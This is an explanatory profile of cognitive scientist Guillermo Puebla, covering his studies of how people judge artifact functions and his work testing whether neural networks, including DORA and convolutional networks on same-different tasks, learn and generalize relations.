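# Guillermo Puebla: career and research on relational reasoning in people and neural networks

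## Who is Guillermo Puebla, and what question runs through his work?

Guillermo Antonio Puebla Ramírez, who publishes as Guillermo Puebla, is a Chilean cognitive scientist and an assistant professor at the Universidad de Tarapacá. On his website, he describes his focus as relational reasoning and generalization in people and artificial intelligence systems. Relational reasoning is reasoning from how things are related rather than from what they look like. He runs experiments with people and uses computer models to simulate the mental processes involved. In most of this work, he asks whether a learner that has picked up a relation such as "same as" or "above" from one set of things can apply it to things it has never encountered.

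| Year | Degree or post | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | BSc in psychology | Universidad de Tarapacá, Arica, Chile |
| 2015 | MPhil in psychology | University of Queensland, Brisbane, Australia |
| 2018 | MSc in psychology | University of Edinburgh, United Kingdom |
| 2021–2022 | Postdoctoral researcher | University of Bristol, United Kingdom |
| 2022 | PhD in psychology | University of Edinburgh |
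| 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher | National Center for Artificial Intelligence, Santiago, Chile |

The MSc appears only in an older CV. Puebla's February 2026 CV omits it, as does the record kept by ANID, Chile's national research agency, which otherwise lists the same degrees and dates. He did his doctorate at Edinburgh with Leonidas (Alex) Doumas and Andrea Martin, and began his post at Bristol with Jeffrey Bowers a year before Edinburgh awarded the degree. Chilean state scholarships supported him in Australia and Edinburgh. Between his first degree and his move to Queensland, he taught quantitative methods at Tarapacá and worked in the university's institutional research unit, and he published his first experiments from there.

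### Relations, roles and neural networks

"The dog chases the cat" and "the cat chases the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Chasing is a relation with two roles, the chaser and the one being chased, and whatever occupies a role is called its filler. In the first sentence, the dog fills the chaser role and the cat fills the other, and in the second they swap. To understand either sentence, a reader has to keep track of which filler goes with which role, as well as the words themselves.

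Storing that pairing is difficult. Suppose a system represents a sentence by switching on one unit each for dog, cat, chaser and chased. Both sentences switch on the same four units, so the system cannot tell them apart. Giving every pairing its own unit, such as "dog-as-chaser", separates the sentences, but "dog-as-chaser" then has nothing in common with "wolf-as-chaser", so the system must relearn for wolves whatever it learned about chasing from dogs. Dynamic binding avoids both problems by temporarily joining a filler to a role while each keeps its own representation. The same dog can be the chaser now and the chased a moment later, and a wolf can become the chaser without the system relearning what chasers do. Researchers disagree about whether a system needs dynamic binding to reason about relations, and Puebla studied this question in his doctoral work.

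The usual alternative is a neural network that learns from examples. Such a network is a computer model made of many simple, connected units. Each unit adds up the signals it receives, giving more weight to those from stronger connections, and passes a signal on. A deep neural network has many layers of these units. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths a little at a time until the network's output is close to the right answer. Nobody writes the rule into the network, so it ends up with whatever connection strengths happened to produce right answers on the training examples.

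A high score on familiar items shows little about what a network has learned, because many different rules give the same answers on those items. For example, if a network is trained to name the chaser using only sentences in which dogs chase cats, it can score perfectly by always answering "dog", even if nothing inside it corresponds to a chaser. Testing it on more sentences about dogs chasing cats, with other adjectives and settings, would not reveal this, but "The cat chases the dog" would. That sentence is an out-of-distribution test, which keeps the same rule as training but uses items generated in a different way. A network that fails the test probably learned something narrower than the relation. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because some other shortcut may work on both the old and new items.

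### What makes a thing a fish-catcher

Puebla's first research, with Sergio Chaigneau, a psychologist at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile, was on how people categorize artifacts (objects made for a purpose) and decide what they are for. It did not involve neural networks. Puebla describes this topic as a longstanding interest alongside his work on relations. But the experiments tested something close to a relational question, which is whether people judge an object by its properties one at a time or by how those properties fit together.

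Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau (2011), in *Is the Centrality of Design History Function an Effect of Causal Knowledge?*, start with the example of an inherited sewing machine cabinet that its owner uses as a table. If a guest admires the table, the owner will most likely reply that it is really a sewing machine cabinet. People tend to classify artifacts by what their makers designed them for, even when they now use them for something else. The favoured explanation was that the maker's purpose causes the object's structure, the structure causes what the object can do, and people give special weight to the root cause.

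Chaigneau already had reasons to doubt this. In *Creators' intentions bias judgments of function independently from causal inferences* (2008), he, Castillo and Martínez had found that participants preferred the function a creator intended but did not infer that the object performed that function more efficiently. When the creator in the story changed her mind about what the object was for, the preference for the original function tended to disappear.

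The 2011 experiments tested the causal explanation more directly. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau invented three artifacts, including a "fish-catcher", a net of plant fibres that could equally well carry stones. In each story, one settler made the net and another used it. They varied whether the maker's purpose, the net's structure, the user's goal and the user's action each fitted fish-catching. For example, the net might have holes, or the user might only be playing. Twenty-four students rated all sixteen combinations from 1 to 7 on whether the object was a fish-catcher.

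For each student the researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

rating = constant + b₁(purpose) + b₂(structure) + b₃(goal) + b₄(action) + pair terms

Each property is coded +1 if it fits and −1 if it does not, and each *b* measures how much that property affected the student's ratings. A pair term is +1 when both properties fit or neither does, and −1 when only one fits. Pair terms therefore measure whether people care about coherence, for instance by giving a lower rating to a net that was made for fishing but cannot hold a fish.

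The first experiment left out whether any fish ended up in the net. Structure had the largest effect, the maker's purpose had a smaller one, and the researchers detected no effect of goal or action. These results roughly fit a causal chain from purpose to structure to outcome. But under the Markov condition of causal models, a strict chain implies that purpose adds no information about the outcome once the structure is known, so the researchers also considered a second model in which purpose has a weak direct link to the outcome.

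In the second experiment, thirty students rated thirty-two stories that did give the outcome. If people regard each link in the chain as certain, purpose, structure and outcome should weigh the same. If they regard the links as merely probable, purpose should weigh most, then structure, then outcome. Outcome weighed reliably more than structure, which fits neither prediction. The pair terms had no reliable effect in either experiment, although earlier research on causal categorization had found large ones. Puebla-Ramírez and Chaigneau concluded that the maker's purpose matters through a route separate from causal reasoning. Their case is good against the simple chain but less convincing against the model with the extra weak link. Apart from the missing pair effects, the case against that model depends on purpose having weighed slightly more than structure, and that difference was too small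 to be reliable.

Puebla and Chaigneau followed this up with four experiments in *Inference and coherence in causal-based artifact categorization* (*Cognition*, 2014). They varied the same five properties (design history, physical structure, the user's intention, the user's action and the functional outcome), but each could now be intact, compromised or not observed. When participants had all five facts, they relied on individual properties and showed no sign of considering whether the facts cohered. When a fact was missing, they inferred it from the others, which then counted for more. For example, someone who isn't told whether a net caught anything can take its intact structure as evidence that it did.

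People do have some causal picture of an artifact, and they seem to use it mainly to fill in missing information. But participants departed from a strict causal model when they inferred a missing property, because they also used information that should have been irrelevant once the immediate causes were known. The 2011 conclusion looks a little too sweeping, since causal knowledge does affect categorization when the information is incomplete.

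### The designer's say

What an object is for can be a separate question from what kind of object it is. In *The Proper Function of Artifacts*, Chaigneau and Puebla (2013) studied an object's "proper function", the function people perceive as its real one. Participants read about an object's origin, its conventional use, and one occasion when someone used it. The user acted in line with the designer's intention, the social convention, both or neither, and an accident always followed.

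The accident lowered people's judgments of conventional and improvised functions, both as the object's real function and for efficiency, but not their judgments of the function the designer had intended. Chaigneau and Puebla took this as evidence against the idea that people value the designer's intention because it predicts good results, since a bad result should then have lowered judgments of the intended function too. They also took it as evidence against the idea that an intention works just as a convention does, since the accident should then have affected both alike.

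Chaigneau and Puebla, now with Enrique Canessa, considered why a designer should have such authority in *Why the designer's intended function is central for proper function assignment* (2016), a *Developmental Review* article on essentialist and normative accounts. On an essentialist account, the designer's intention matters because people treat it as the hidden cause that makes the object what it is. On a normative account, it matters because of social rules about what an object is properly for. Ownership is one of the article's keywords. The 2011 and 2013 results pose a problem for an essentialism built on causal reasoning, but they do not by themselves establish a normative account, because neither experiment varied who had the right to decide what the object was for.

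The design scholars Moroni and De Franco cite the 2013 and 2016 articles in *On the multiplicity of artifacts* (2025) for the view that an artifact's function is, at first sight, the one its maker gave it, and they base a classification of artifacts on this view. They add that an artifact's structure limits its function, so a broom cannot fly even if its maker intended it to.

### Children and the broken tool

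If adults defer to designers, at what age do they start? In *The role of conventionality and design in children's function judgments*, Fong, Puebla and Nielsen (2024) adapted the accident experiment for 150 children, 80 aged four and five and 70 aged six to eight. Frankie Fong and Puebla were joint first authors. Puebla contributed to the study's conception, method, testing and analysis, and Mark Nielsen of the University of Queensland supervised.

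Each child heard four stories about unfamiliar tools. One was a "toma", which could catch fish or carry bottles. Depending on the group, the experimenter said that everybody used it for catching fish, or that somebody had made it for catching fish. In the malfunction groups, a character then tried to catch fish with it, but the fish all jumped out. The same character then used it to carry bottles successfully. At the end, the experimenter asked what the toma was really for. A baseline group heard about the malfunction but was not told what people used the toma for or what it was made for.

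The supplement to *The Role of Conventionality and Design in Children's Function Judgments* gives the average number of times, out of four, that children chose the function in question. Guessing would average 2, and an asterisk marks scores reliably different from 2.

| What the children heard | Ages 4–5 | Ages 6–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Convention, no malfunction | 2.94* | 2.93* |
| Design, no malfunction | 2.56 | 3.14* |
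| Convention, then malfunction | 2.56 | 2.00 |
| Design, then malfunction | 1.81 | 1.43 |
| No hint, then malfunction | 1.13* | 0.86* |

Without a hint, children of both ages avoided the function that had failed. With a hint about convention or design, they chose at about chance, which Fong and colleagues interpret as partial resistance to evidence of the failure. When nothing went wrong, the older children followed both kinds of hint, while the younger ones reliably followed only convention. Because adults in the 2013 study had favored the designer's intention even after an accident, Fong and colleagues infer that convention matters first and the designer's intention becomes the main influence later.

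The evidence for an age difference is weaker than that account suggests. The overall analysis found no effect of age and no sign that the hints worked differently in the two age groups. The developmental claim comes from comparing each group, of sixteen younger or fourteen older children, separately with chance. The younger children's score for design without a malfunction narrowly missed the cut-off for statistical significance (a test value of 2.06, against a cut-off of about 2.13), so testing a few more children might have erased the contrast. The gap between children and adults is larger, but it comes from comparing two separate studies that used different objects and stories. Fong and colleagues point out that the children saw drawings, not tools they could handle, and that the study did not compare cultures.

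## What did he work on with Doumas and Martin at Edinburgh?

As a doctoral student, Puebla wrote on his Edinburgh profile that he wanted to know which classes of models can learn relations, and what people need beforehand to learn them, perhaps biases toward certain kinds of solution or innate processing modules. His supervisors already had a candidate answer in DORA (Discovery Of Relations by Analogy), a neural network that learns explicit relations by comparing examples. Doumas had published it with John Hummel and Catherine Sandhofer in 2008. Martin, who worked at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in the Netherlands, had applied similar ideas to language with Doumas. According to his CV, Puebla first published with both of them in 2017, on how people detect similarity and relative magnitude. He later led a study of what goes wrong in networks without dynamic binding, and helped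 extend DORA, which has dynamic binding.

### The wrong diners

In *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (2021), Puebla, Martin and Doumas tested networks without binding, in reply to people who thought binding unnecessary. Timothy Rogers and James McClelland had argued in 2014 that an older family of story-reading networks joins fillers to roles well enough without representing the two separately. In 2018 Milena Rabovsky, Steven Hansen and McClelland argued from the success of Google's translation system that explicit structure is an obstacle to capturing the regularities of language. Puebla, Martin and Doumas gave a network of each kind the same stories and questions. Puebla was the first author, and he hosts the code.

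A program generated the stories from five scripts. In the restaurant script, two people decide to go to a restaurant. The next sentences give its quality and distance, and later ones cover the wine, the bill, the tip and the change. The names vary from story to story, but expensive restaurants are always far away and cheap ones are always near. After the story, the network receives a cue such as "tipped" and has to return the whole sentence that contained it, for example "Anne tipped waiter big". In their 2019 preprint of the study, Puebla and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if every filler in it was right.

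The older network was the Story Gestalt model, which Mark St. John published in 1992. It takes in a story one sentence at a time, compresses the story so far into a pattern across 100 units, and answers questions from that pattern. As in the "dog-as-chaser" scheme, each of its 137 input units stands for a filler already in a role, so "Albert as agent" and "Albert as recipient" are unrelated units.

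The newer one was a sequence-to-sequence network with attention, the design behind Google's 2016 translation system. One part of the network reads a story word by word and turns the words into a series of patterns. Another part writes the answer, also word by word. For each word of the answer, the attention mechanism gives every input pattern a weight. The network then adds the weighted patterns together, so it can draw mostly on the part of the story that matters for that word. The network also starts with ready-made word codes, which are similar for words used in similar contexts.

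Puebla and colleagues trained the Story Gestalt model on a million stories and the newer network on half a million. They then changed what was typical about the stories but kept the roles the same. In the "concept violation" test, Lois and Albert went to a restaurant, although they had appeared only in other kinds of story during training. In the "correlation violation" test, a restaurant was both expensive and nearby. In the third test, the sentences came in random order. In all three tests, the correct answer was a sentence the network had just processed.

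Puebla and colleagues reported these shares of correct answers in a 2019 conference paper:

| Test | Story Gestalt | Sequence-to-sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (nothing changed) | 87.2% | 95.4% |
| Concept violation | 7.9% | 99.6% |
| Correlation violation | 21.6% | 15.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 65.4% | 52.3% |

When Lois tipped the waiter, the Story Gestalt model usually named one of the regular characters instead, such as Barbara or Clement. The newer network made almost no mistakes with Lois, and did slightly better than on ordinary stories. But when a story stated that an expensive restaurant was near, both networks mostly answered that it was far away, which was worse than guessing between "near" and "far" at random.

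The journal version describes two simulations and the 2019 versions describe three tests, but the conclusion is the same. Each model fell below chance under at least one change, and Puebla and colleagues attribute this to the lack of dynamic binding. A system that keeps the role "distance" separate from whatever fills it would put "near" into that role, no matter how many distant, expensive restaurants appeared in its training. On this view, the newer network succeeded with Lois without binding, because its word codes for Lois and Anne were already similar, which put Lois close to names that had appeared in restaurants during training.

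The tests show that neither network reliably used the information in the story. It is harder to establish whether missing binding is the reason. During training, a restaurant's price always predicted its distance, so a network was never penalised in a million stories for relying on price and ignoring the stated distance. The Story Gestalt model can also fill in a missing sentence. If a story about an expensive restaurant leaves out the distance, the model supplies "far". In the correlation test, it did much the same thing even when the story stated the distance. A network could in principle bind roles to fillers and still answer from a strong expectation instead of the stated information.

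Puebla and colleagues say that a binding model would easily pass, but they did not run one on the stories in the 2019 papers, and that comparison would have helped. They did not test human readers either. They assumed, plausibly, that a person told a restaurant is nearby would not answer that it is far away. They also suspected that attention, which seemed to help with Lois, made the newer network depend more on the perfect correlation. They couldn't check this, because without attention the network got only about half of even the ordinary questions right.

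The choice of test items was still an advance on some earlier work. *Learning to perform role-filler binding with schematic knowledge* (2021), a paper by another group, points out that several earlier networks had passed role-filler tests that reused the fillers from training. A network can pass such tests by remembering which fillers usually go with which roles. Puebla and colleagues also accepted that some neural networks can bind roles to fillers. They named three, including DORA, that do it through the timing of their units' activity.

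### How DORA gets from positions to relations

The 2008 version of DORA could learn to represent a relation as something with roles, but its inputs mostly had hand-coded features such as "higher". *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization* (*Psychological Review*, 2022) addresses this limitation. Doumas was the lead author and Puebla the second of four, with Martin and Hummel. The 2022 model combines DORA with LISA, a model of analogy that Hummel, of the University of Illinois, had earlier built with Keith Holyoak.

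Their main example was a pair of video games, Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. In Pong, the paddle moves up and down at the side, and the player tries to get the ball past an opponent. The games look different and the paddles move in different directions, but in both it helps to keep the paddle lined up with the ball. Doumas and colleagues wanted a model that could learn this in one game and use it in the other straight away.

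DORA begins with objects that have absolute properties, such as a size or a horizontal position. Suppose that a larger size switches on more units. The difference between objects *a* and *b* is then

E(a, b) = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the activity of unit *i* for each object. If *a* switches on five units and *b* three, the answer is +2. Swap the objects and it is −2, and if they are the same size it is 0. The amount depends on the particular objects, but the sign doesn't. Plus always means "more", zero "same" and minus "less", for sizes and positions that the model has never come across as well as for familiar ones.

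The network does this subtraction indirectly, through competition between units. Each object has a unit that suppresses the other object's unit, and the unit for the larger object wins first because it receives more input. Other units respond to the outcome. They start with random connections to a pool of feature units, and through learning each comes to activate a different set of them. These sets then represent "more", "same" and "less".

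At this point "more" is one of an object's many features, mixed in with its color and shape. To separate it out, DORA compares two objects, such as a ball and a paddle on different screens that are each higher than something else. Both objects activate the features they share, so those features receive about twice as much input as the rest. DORA then recruits a new unit and strengthens its connections to the active features in proportion to their activity. The new unit therefore represents mostly what the ball and the paddle have in common, being higher than something. Repeated comparisons refine this representation, which can then serve as a role for any object.

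A role like "higher than something" tends to occur with a complementary role, because whenever a ball is higher, something else is lower. DORA lines up two scenes with both roles, and another new unit learns to respond to the two role-filler pairs together. That unit represents the full relation, "above".

The model uses timing to bind each role to its object. To represent a ball above a paddle, the units for "higher", "ball", "lower" and "paddle" fire repeatedly in that order. For a paddle above a ball, the same units fire in the order "higher", "paddle", "lower", "ball". The timing of a unit's firing shows what it is bound to and is independent of how strongly it fires, so changing the binding doesn't change how the ball and the paddle are represented. In a 2019 preprint from the project, *Relation learning in a neurocomputational architecture supports cross-domain transfer*, Doumas, Puebla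 and colleagues matched these cycles to brain rhythms, assuming roughly 60 to 80 cycles a second for single roles and objects, 30 to 40 for role-object pairs and about 10 for whole relations. The 2022 theory doesn't require the brain to use timing, because any signal would work if it could vary independently of how active the units are.

### From Breakout to Pong

DORA uses reinforcement learning to learn how to act on the relations it recognizes. This method adjusts a player's choices according to the rewards that follow them. In Breakout, it can produce a rule such as "if the paddle is left of the ball, move right".

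DORA then uses analogy to apply the rule to a new game. In an example from Doumas and colleagues, Fido chases Rosie and Rosie is scared, while in a second situation Spot chases Bowser. DORA matches the two chases, which pairs Rosie with Bowser, and then copies "scared" from Rosie to Bowser. In the same way, it can match "left of" in Breakout to "above" in Pong, so keeping the paddle in line with the ball horizontally becomes keeping it in line vertically.

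In the simulations, DORA learned Breakout and then generalised to Pong on its first exposure. It could also learn its relations from pictures of three-dimensional shapes, use them to learn one game, and generalise from that to the other. For contrast, the 2019 preprint cites an earlier result in which a deep neural network trained on Pong took longer to learn Breakout than an untrained network. Doumas and colleagues think such networks memorise what to do for particular arrangements of the screen. Someone who learned Pong that way would not know what to do on a screen twice as tall, while someone who learned to match the ball's height could keep playing.

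People do transfer skills between related games, but the comparison between DORA and deep networks is uneven. A preprocessor supplied by the researchers divides the picture into objects for DORA and records each one's position and size, whereas a network that starts from pixels must learn to detect the ball. Another of the 2022 simulations is more informative because it compares versions of DORA. When Doumas and colleagues removed the structured format of DORA's relations, the model no longer generalised. This is good evidence that the structure matters in DORA, although it leaves open whether some other kind of network could generalise without it.

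Besides the preprocessor, Doumas and colleagues also built in the circuit that compares magnitudes. They fixed many of its connections and chose its new settings so that it would behave as the equation requires. They describe the model as learning relations without feedback and without being given a set of relations in advance. This is fair for "above", which DORA assembles from simpler parts, but less convincing for "more", "same" and "less", since they designed the circuit to tell those three apart. They are fairly open about this, and suggest that people too may be biased to find a few very basic relations and build the rest from them. If so, that would be one answer to the question on Puebla's profile about what a learner needs to start with.

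Doumas and colleagues also claim that the relations DORA learned from simple scenes worked in analogy problems for adults, and that the course of its learning resembled how children come to understand relations. They say that LISA and DORA together account for more than 100 findings about human perception and thought. That count covers many papers, most of them from before Puebla joined the project.

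### Learning which relations matter

Even a simple game contains many relations. The paddle is left of the ball, below it and perhaps moving toward it, and most of these relations are irrelevant to the next move. Puebla and Doumas built a separate model, the Relational Regression Tree Learner, to find the few worth attending to. Puebla lists the work as a 2022 preprint, *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards*. That October Puebla, by then at Bristol, gave a talk on it with the same title.

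The model learns a value, *Q*, for each action in each kind of situation. *Q* estimates how much reward will follow, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. After every move, the model corrects its estimate with the standard Q-learning update:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action taken and *r* the reward received. The "max" term is the value of the best action in the next situation, *s′*. The discount γ sets how much the future counts, and α sets how far the estimate moves with each update. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the action earns 1 point and the best next action is worth 3. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α at 0.1, the model moves its estimate a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7, which gives 2.17.

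The model grows a decision tree for each action and distinguishes between situations only when there is evidence that the distinction matters. A simple learner would keep a table with a row for every possible situation. With the relations that Puebla and Doumas used, that table would need 78,732 rows for Pong and more than 824 billion for Demon Attack, a shooting game with many more objects.

In Breakout, the tree for "move left" begins as a single group containing every situation, with one estimated value for all of them. But moving left works well when the paddle is to the right of the ball and tends to lose the ball when the paddle is to the left, so the values in the group vary widely. The model tracks how these values would divide under each candidate relation. It splits the tree on a relation if the values would be much less scattered within the new groups than in the old one and a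 statistical test indicates that this is unlikely to be chance. In the best run, every action's tree split on horizontal position. The resulting rule was to move left if the paddle is right of the ball, move right if it is left of the ball, and press "fire" if they are level. "Fire" was better than doing nothing because the game doesn't start until the player presses it.

Puebla and Doumas compared two ways of splitting the tree. One uses all three values, "more", "same" and "less". The other tests only whether a relation is true or false. If the paddle is not to the right of the ball, for example, it could be in line with the ball or to its left, and the tree needs another split to separate these cases. On Breakout, eight of ten runs with three-way splits averaged above 50 points, compared with three of ten with true/false splits.

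The results for Pong were less clear. The three best runs with three-way splits scored about 14 points out of a possible 21, and the best true/false run scored about nine. But only seven of the ten three-way runs beat random play, compared with eight of the ten true/false runs. The opponent follows the ball well, so a beginner hardly ever scores. Puebla and Doumas therefore added a small reward for every moment the player stayed in the game, but some runs never earned any other reward. On Demon Attack, all the runs beat random play, even when the random player never stopped shooting. Seven of the three-way runs averaged above 2,500 points, while the best true/false run reached about 1,700.

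Some of the runs went badly because the model cannot undo a bad split. In the worst Pong run, two of the trees split first on whether the ball was moving up or down, and nothing they learned later could make up for it. Puebla and Doumas acknowledge this limitation and suggest borrowing methods that other researchers have developed for restructuring trees. They also point out that the statistical test depends on how often a relation comes up, so the model can overlook one that is rare but important.

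This model gets help similar to DORA's. A preprocessor locates the objects, and Puebla and Doumas chose the relations the model could consider. For Demon Attack, they left out how the objects were moving and included almost no relations except those between the player and something else. The model learns which of the listed relations to use, and its rules are about a particular paddle and ball. It learned to follow the ball separately in Breakout and Pong. Puebla and Doumas suggest that people turn such specific rules into general ones by comparing them, much as DORA compares scenes, but they left combining the two models for later work.

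## What did he find in Jeffrey Bowers' lab at Bristol?

When Puebla arrived in Bristol in 2021, Jeffrey Bowers was already running a project on generalization, the subject of Puebla's doctoral work. The project, Generalization in Mind and Machine, compared how people and neural networks apply what they have learned to new cases in vision, memory, language, reasoning and game playing. It ran from September 2017 to August 2022, according to the University of Bristol. The European Research Council funded it with an Advanced Grant, which Bowers puts at about 2.5 million euros.

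The project addressed an old dispute about whether the mind uses symbols. On the symbolic view, people build complex representations out of parts that stay the same wherever they occur, as "dog" does whether the dog is chasing or being chased. Supporters of nonsymbolic theories think human-like intelligence doesn't need such parts, and most deep neural networks lack them. Bowers planned to test networks on tasks that supporters of the symbolic view say require symbols. According to the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's research database, success by ordinary networks would undermine one of the main reasons for believing in symbols. Bowers had long argued for the symbolic view himself, so the tests could count against his own position.

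Puebla organized the project's seminar series in 2022, according to his CV. The University of Bristol lists Tom Griffiths of Princeton and Rylan Schaeffer of Stanford among the group's speakers. Griffiths spoke about how to find cases where a network behaves like people but represents things differently. Schaeffer argued in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that the results of some network models of the brain may come from incidental design choices.

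### The dispute over "same" and "different"

Puebla's main work at Bristol was on the same-different task, in which a network decides whether two shapes in an image are identical apart from their position. The usual version comes from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a set of 23 problems that François Fleuret and colleagues published in 2011. Each image contains two random closed curves in thin black outline on white. Most of the networks in the dispute were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole image. This was then the standard design for image recognition.

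Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks, with two to six convolutional layers, on all 23 problems. The networks did worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position. To rule out differences between the pictures as the cause, Kim and colleagues then asked both kinds of question about the same images, each containing two small random patterns. Their network learned almost at once to tell whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. It had more trouble learning to tell whether they were identical, and when the patterns could appear anywhere in a large area, more than half of the training runs never got above chance.

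Kim and colleagues suspected that the network was learning a separate template for each arrangement of the two patterns, and that each template subtracted one region of the picture from another. A larger area allows more arrangements and so requires more templates. When they built a "Siamese" network, which receives each pattern in a separate channel, the difficulty disappeared. They concluded that a network probably needs something like attention or perceptual grouping to pick out individual objects before it can compare them.

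Two other groups replied that the networks had been too small or too old. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify photographs, in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. With 28,000 training images, it reached high accuracy on every problem. Messina, Amato and colleagues (2021) trained a range of networks on 400,000 images per problem in *Solving the same-different task with convolutional neural networks*. On the problem with two outlines, the 18-layer ResNet got 99.2% right, while the older AlexNet stayed at 50% in two of three setups.

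Puebla and Bowers thought these successes did not settle the main question. The same program had drawn the training and test images, so the networks were not tested out of distribution and could have passed by relying on some regularity in how the program draws.

### Nine new sets of images

Puebla and Bowers (2021), in *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?*, a conference paper, reported four simulations. The full study, Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, appeared in the *Journal of Vision* with six simulations and more kinds of network. Both papers use nine new sets of images that keep the rule of the two-outline problem but change how the shapes look:

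- **Irregular, regular and open:** irregular polygons, regular polygons, and irregular polygons with a gap in the outline.
- **Wider line, random color and filled:** irregular polygons drawn with a line two pixels wide instead of one, in a random color, or filled in black.
- **Scrambled:** regular polygons, where a "different" pair is a polygon and a cut-up version of itself.
- **Lines:** in the 2022 paper, bent lines made from two open squares, where the squares in a "different" pair join on opposite sides. In the 2021 paper, each object was instead two unconnected vertical lines, and the two objects in a "different" pair had different gaps between their lines.
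- **Arrows:** arrows with one or two heads, where the heads in a "different" pair point the opposite way.

In the first simulation, Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on 28,000 of the original outlines and then tested them on 5,600 images from each set. They trained ten copies of every network because copies of the same design can behave differently after training.

They scored the networks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A network gives each image a number for how likely it is to be "same". AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen "same" image gets a higher number than a randomly chosen "different" one. Suppose two "same" images get 0.9 and 0.6, and two "different" images get 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairings, only 0.6 against 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, so a network that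 gives all filled shapes higher numbers than outlines but still ranks "same" above "different" gets an AUC of 1.

In the 2022 paper, a score of at least 0.9 counts as "outstanding", 0.8 to 0.9 as "excellent", 0.7 to 0.8 as "acceptable" and anything lower as "poor". These labels are generous, since a network with an "excellent" 0.8 still gets one pairing in five wrong.

All the networks scored above 0.9 on new images of the original kind, which confirmed what Funke and Messina had found. The best version of ResNet-50 was also excellent or better on the irregular, regular and open polygons, which look most like the training images. It was acceptable on the wider lines and the scrambled shapes, and poor on the other four sets.

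ResNet-50 handled irregular polygons well as outlines, for example, but when they were filled with black its score fell to 0.7 or below, which means it ranked at least three in ten pairings wrongly. A person comparing two shapes would hardly notice the filling. But a thin line has white on both sides, while the edge of a filled shape has black on one side, so a network that matches patterns of thin lines loses much of what it was using.

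### Giving the networks more help

Training on outlines alone may have been too narrow, so in the second simulation Puebla and Bowers trained the networks on the original images and eight of the new sets, then tested them on the ninth. This helped a good deal. In the 2021 paper, ResNet-50 became good or better at filled shapes it had never seen. Puebla and Bowers attributed this to the wider lines now included in the training, which look somewhat like filled shapes. The lines and the arrows, which resemble little else in the collection, remained difficult in both papers.

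A network might also fail on arrows because it had never processed an arrow. To deal with this, the third simulation added a second task, which was to say whether the lower shape was to the right or left of the upper one. The networks learned this task on all ten sets, but learned same-different only on the original outlines. During training, the quantity to reduce was

total error = Σ [*w* × (same-different error) + (position error)]

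summed over the images, with *w* equal to 1 for an original outline and 0 for anything else. The networks thus had plenty of practice with arrows, but nobody told them whether two arrows matched. They became almost perfect at the position task on every set, and their same-different scores on the new sets improved unevenly. When the second task was to name the set an image came from, the scores were worse.

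The fourth simulation combined the varied training with the position task. In the fifth, the networks trained on both tasks with all ten sets and were then tested on four new ones: rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The connected squares differed from the bent lines only by one added horizontal stroke. The networks still told left from right almost perfectly, but their same-different scores were acceptable only for the rectangles. They mostly mistook different shapes for identical ones.

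In the first five simulations, Puebla and Bowers tested ResNet-50, a ResNet with 152 layers, and the relation network, which Adam Santoro and colleagues had designed in 2017 for questions about how things are related. The relation network forms every possible pair of positions in the image, runs the features of each pair through the same small network, and adds up the results. A position can contain part of a shape, two shapes or only background, so these are not pairs of objects. The relation network often did better than the ResNets, but it failed on much the same sets.

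The sixth simulation used Siamese networks, because Kim and colleagues had found that these learned the task easily. When the networks received each shape in its own channel and were trained on all the new sets introduced earlier, their score on connected squares rose from poor to excellent. But Siamese networks trained only on irregular polygons still scored poorly on the scrambled shapes and bent lines, so Puebla and Bowers concluded that separating the objects is not enough.

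The table gives the sets on which the networks scored poorly in the 2022 paper.

| Simulation | Same-different training | Second task | Sets with a poor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original outlines | None | ResNet-50: random color, filled, lines, arrows. Relation network: random color, lines, arrows |
| 2 | All sets but the one tested | None | All networks: lines. ResNet-152 also: scrambled, random color, arrows |
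| 3 | Original outlines | Left or right | Both ResNets: lines, arrows. Relation network: arrows |
| 4 | All sets but the one tested | Left or right | All networks: lines |
| 5 | All ten sets | Left or right | All networks: straight lines, connected squares, connected circles |
| 6 | Irregular polygons, in separate channels | None | Both Siamese networks: scrambled, lines. ResNet-152 version also: random color |

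### Had the networks learned no relation at all?

Puebla and Bowers say that the networks did not learn "same" and "different", and that the deep convolutional networks of the time could not learn them. "Once you grasp a relation, you can apply it to whatever comes to you," Puebla told Quanta Magazine for *Same or Different?* (2021). The results show that none of the networks met this standard, because none had a notion of sameness that it could apply to every shape.

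The networks may have failed at encoding the shapes, which they have to do before they can compare them. The position task was meant to show that the networks could process the new images, but it only requires knowing where each shape is. A network can tell that one arrow is to the left of another without registering which way either of them points. If it encodes left-pointing and right-pointing arrows almost identically, it will answer "same" even if it compares them perfectly. Most of the networks' mistakes in the fifth simulation were "same" answers to "different" pairs. In several of the hardest sets, the two shapes in a "different" pair have the same parts arranged differently. Asking the networks which way a single arrow points would have been a better control.

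Puebla and Bowers also did not test people on these images, but assumed they would do well. That assumption is easy to accept for filled polygons, but less so for the straight lines, which could differ in length by as little as 4 pixels.

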